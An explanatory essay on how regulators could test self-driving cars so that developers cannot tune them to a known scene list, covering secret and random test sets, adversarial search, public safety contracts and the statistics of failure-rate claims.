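Suppose a car fails in 5% of possible scenes. Its developer can train it to pass every scene in a fixed test of 100, but it has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 new scenes drawn by the regulator. Before the test, the regulator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of scenes, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. This would show that nobody had changed the scenes to suit a company. Others could then repeat the test if they had the list and the software.

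Retests need new scenes as well. In the example, the first test would expose about five failures, and the developer could correct only those. The car would then pass the old list while still failing in nearly 5% of other scenes. UN negotiators are discussing a version of this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposal under which an assessor who finds an apparent failure gives the results to the manufacturer, who repeats the same tests and develops a remedy if the results agree. Repeating the tests is a fair way to settle whether the car failed, but newly drawn scenes would be better for checking the remedy.

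SAE has proposed that assessors who notice missing scenarios should tell the manufacturer and request more evidence under agreed protocols, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This would improve the safety case, but the manufacturer would know in advance what assessors would check. The EU's newer approach gives authorities more freedom. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that it sets requirements for a range of conditions without limiting the possible test cases, and lets regulators retest vehicles already on sale.

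Testing with random scenes from a published generator still has a weakness, because developers can train on the generator. If the generator is broad and realistic, this would mostly teach the car to drive well, but if it is narrow, the car could learn its quirks. An independent laboratory could therefore keep a second set of scenes secret, built with different software and real objects. An outside panel that includes disability groups and emergency services could inspect these scenes in confidence. The laboratory shouldn't depend on manufacturers for its income.

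The laboratory could also run an adversarial search against each car. This would find more faults than random scenes, but every car would face a different test. The laboratory also couldn't estimate the crash rate in normal traffic from the number of crashes without the weighting used in dense reinforcement learning. It makes more sense to use random scenes for the pass mark and adversarial ones to look for faults that the manufacturer must explain or fix.

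The public also needs to know what to expect from a car that has passed the test. An opinion article on Streetsblog proposes a plain-language "safety contract" that explains how a robotaxi behaves around school buses, cyclists, blocked lanes and emergency crews. A city could compare the contract with what its residents see, and publishing the contract wouldn't reveal any test scenes.

Even a well-designed test can support only a limited claim. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than one in a million scenes, the car would have to pass about 3 million random scenes without a failure. That is possible only in simulation, so the claim would also depend on how accurate the simulator is. The test also needs a minimum number of scenes for each small group of road users. If only ten of the 3 million scenes include wheelchair users and the car passes all ten, it could still fail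 in a quarter of such scenes.
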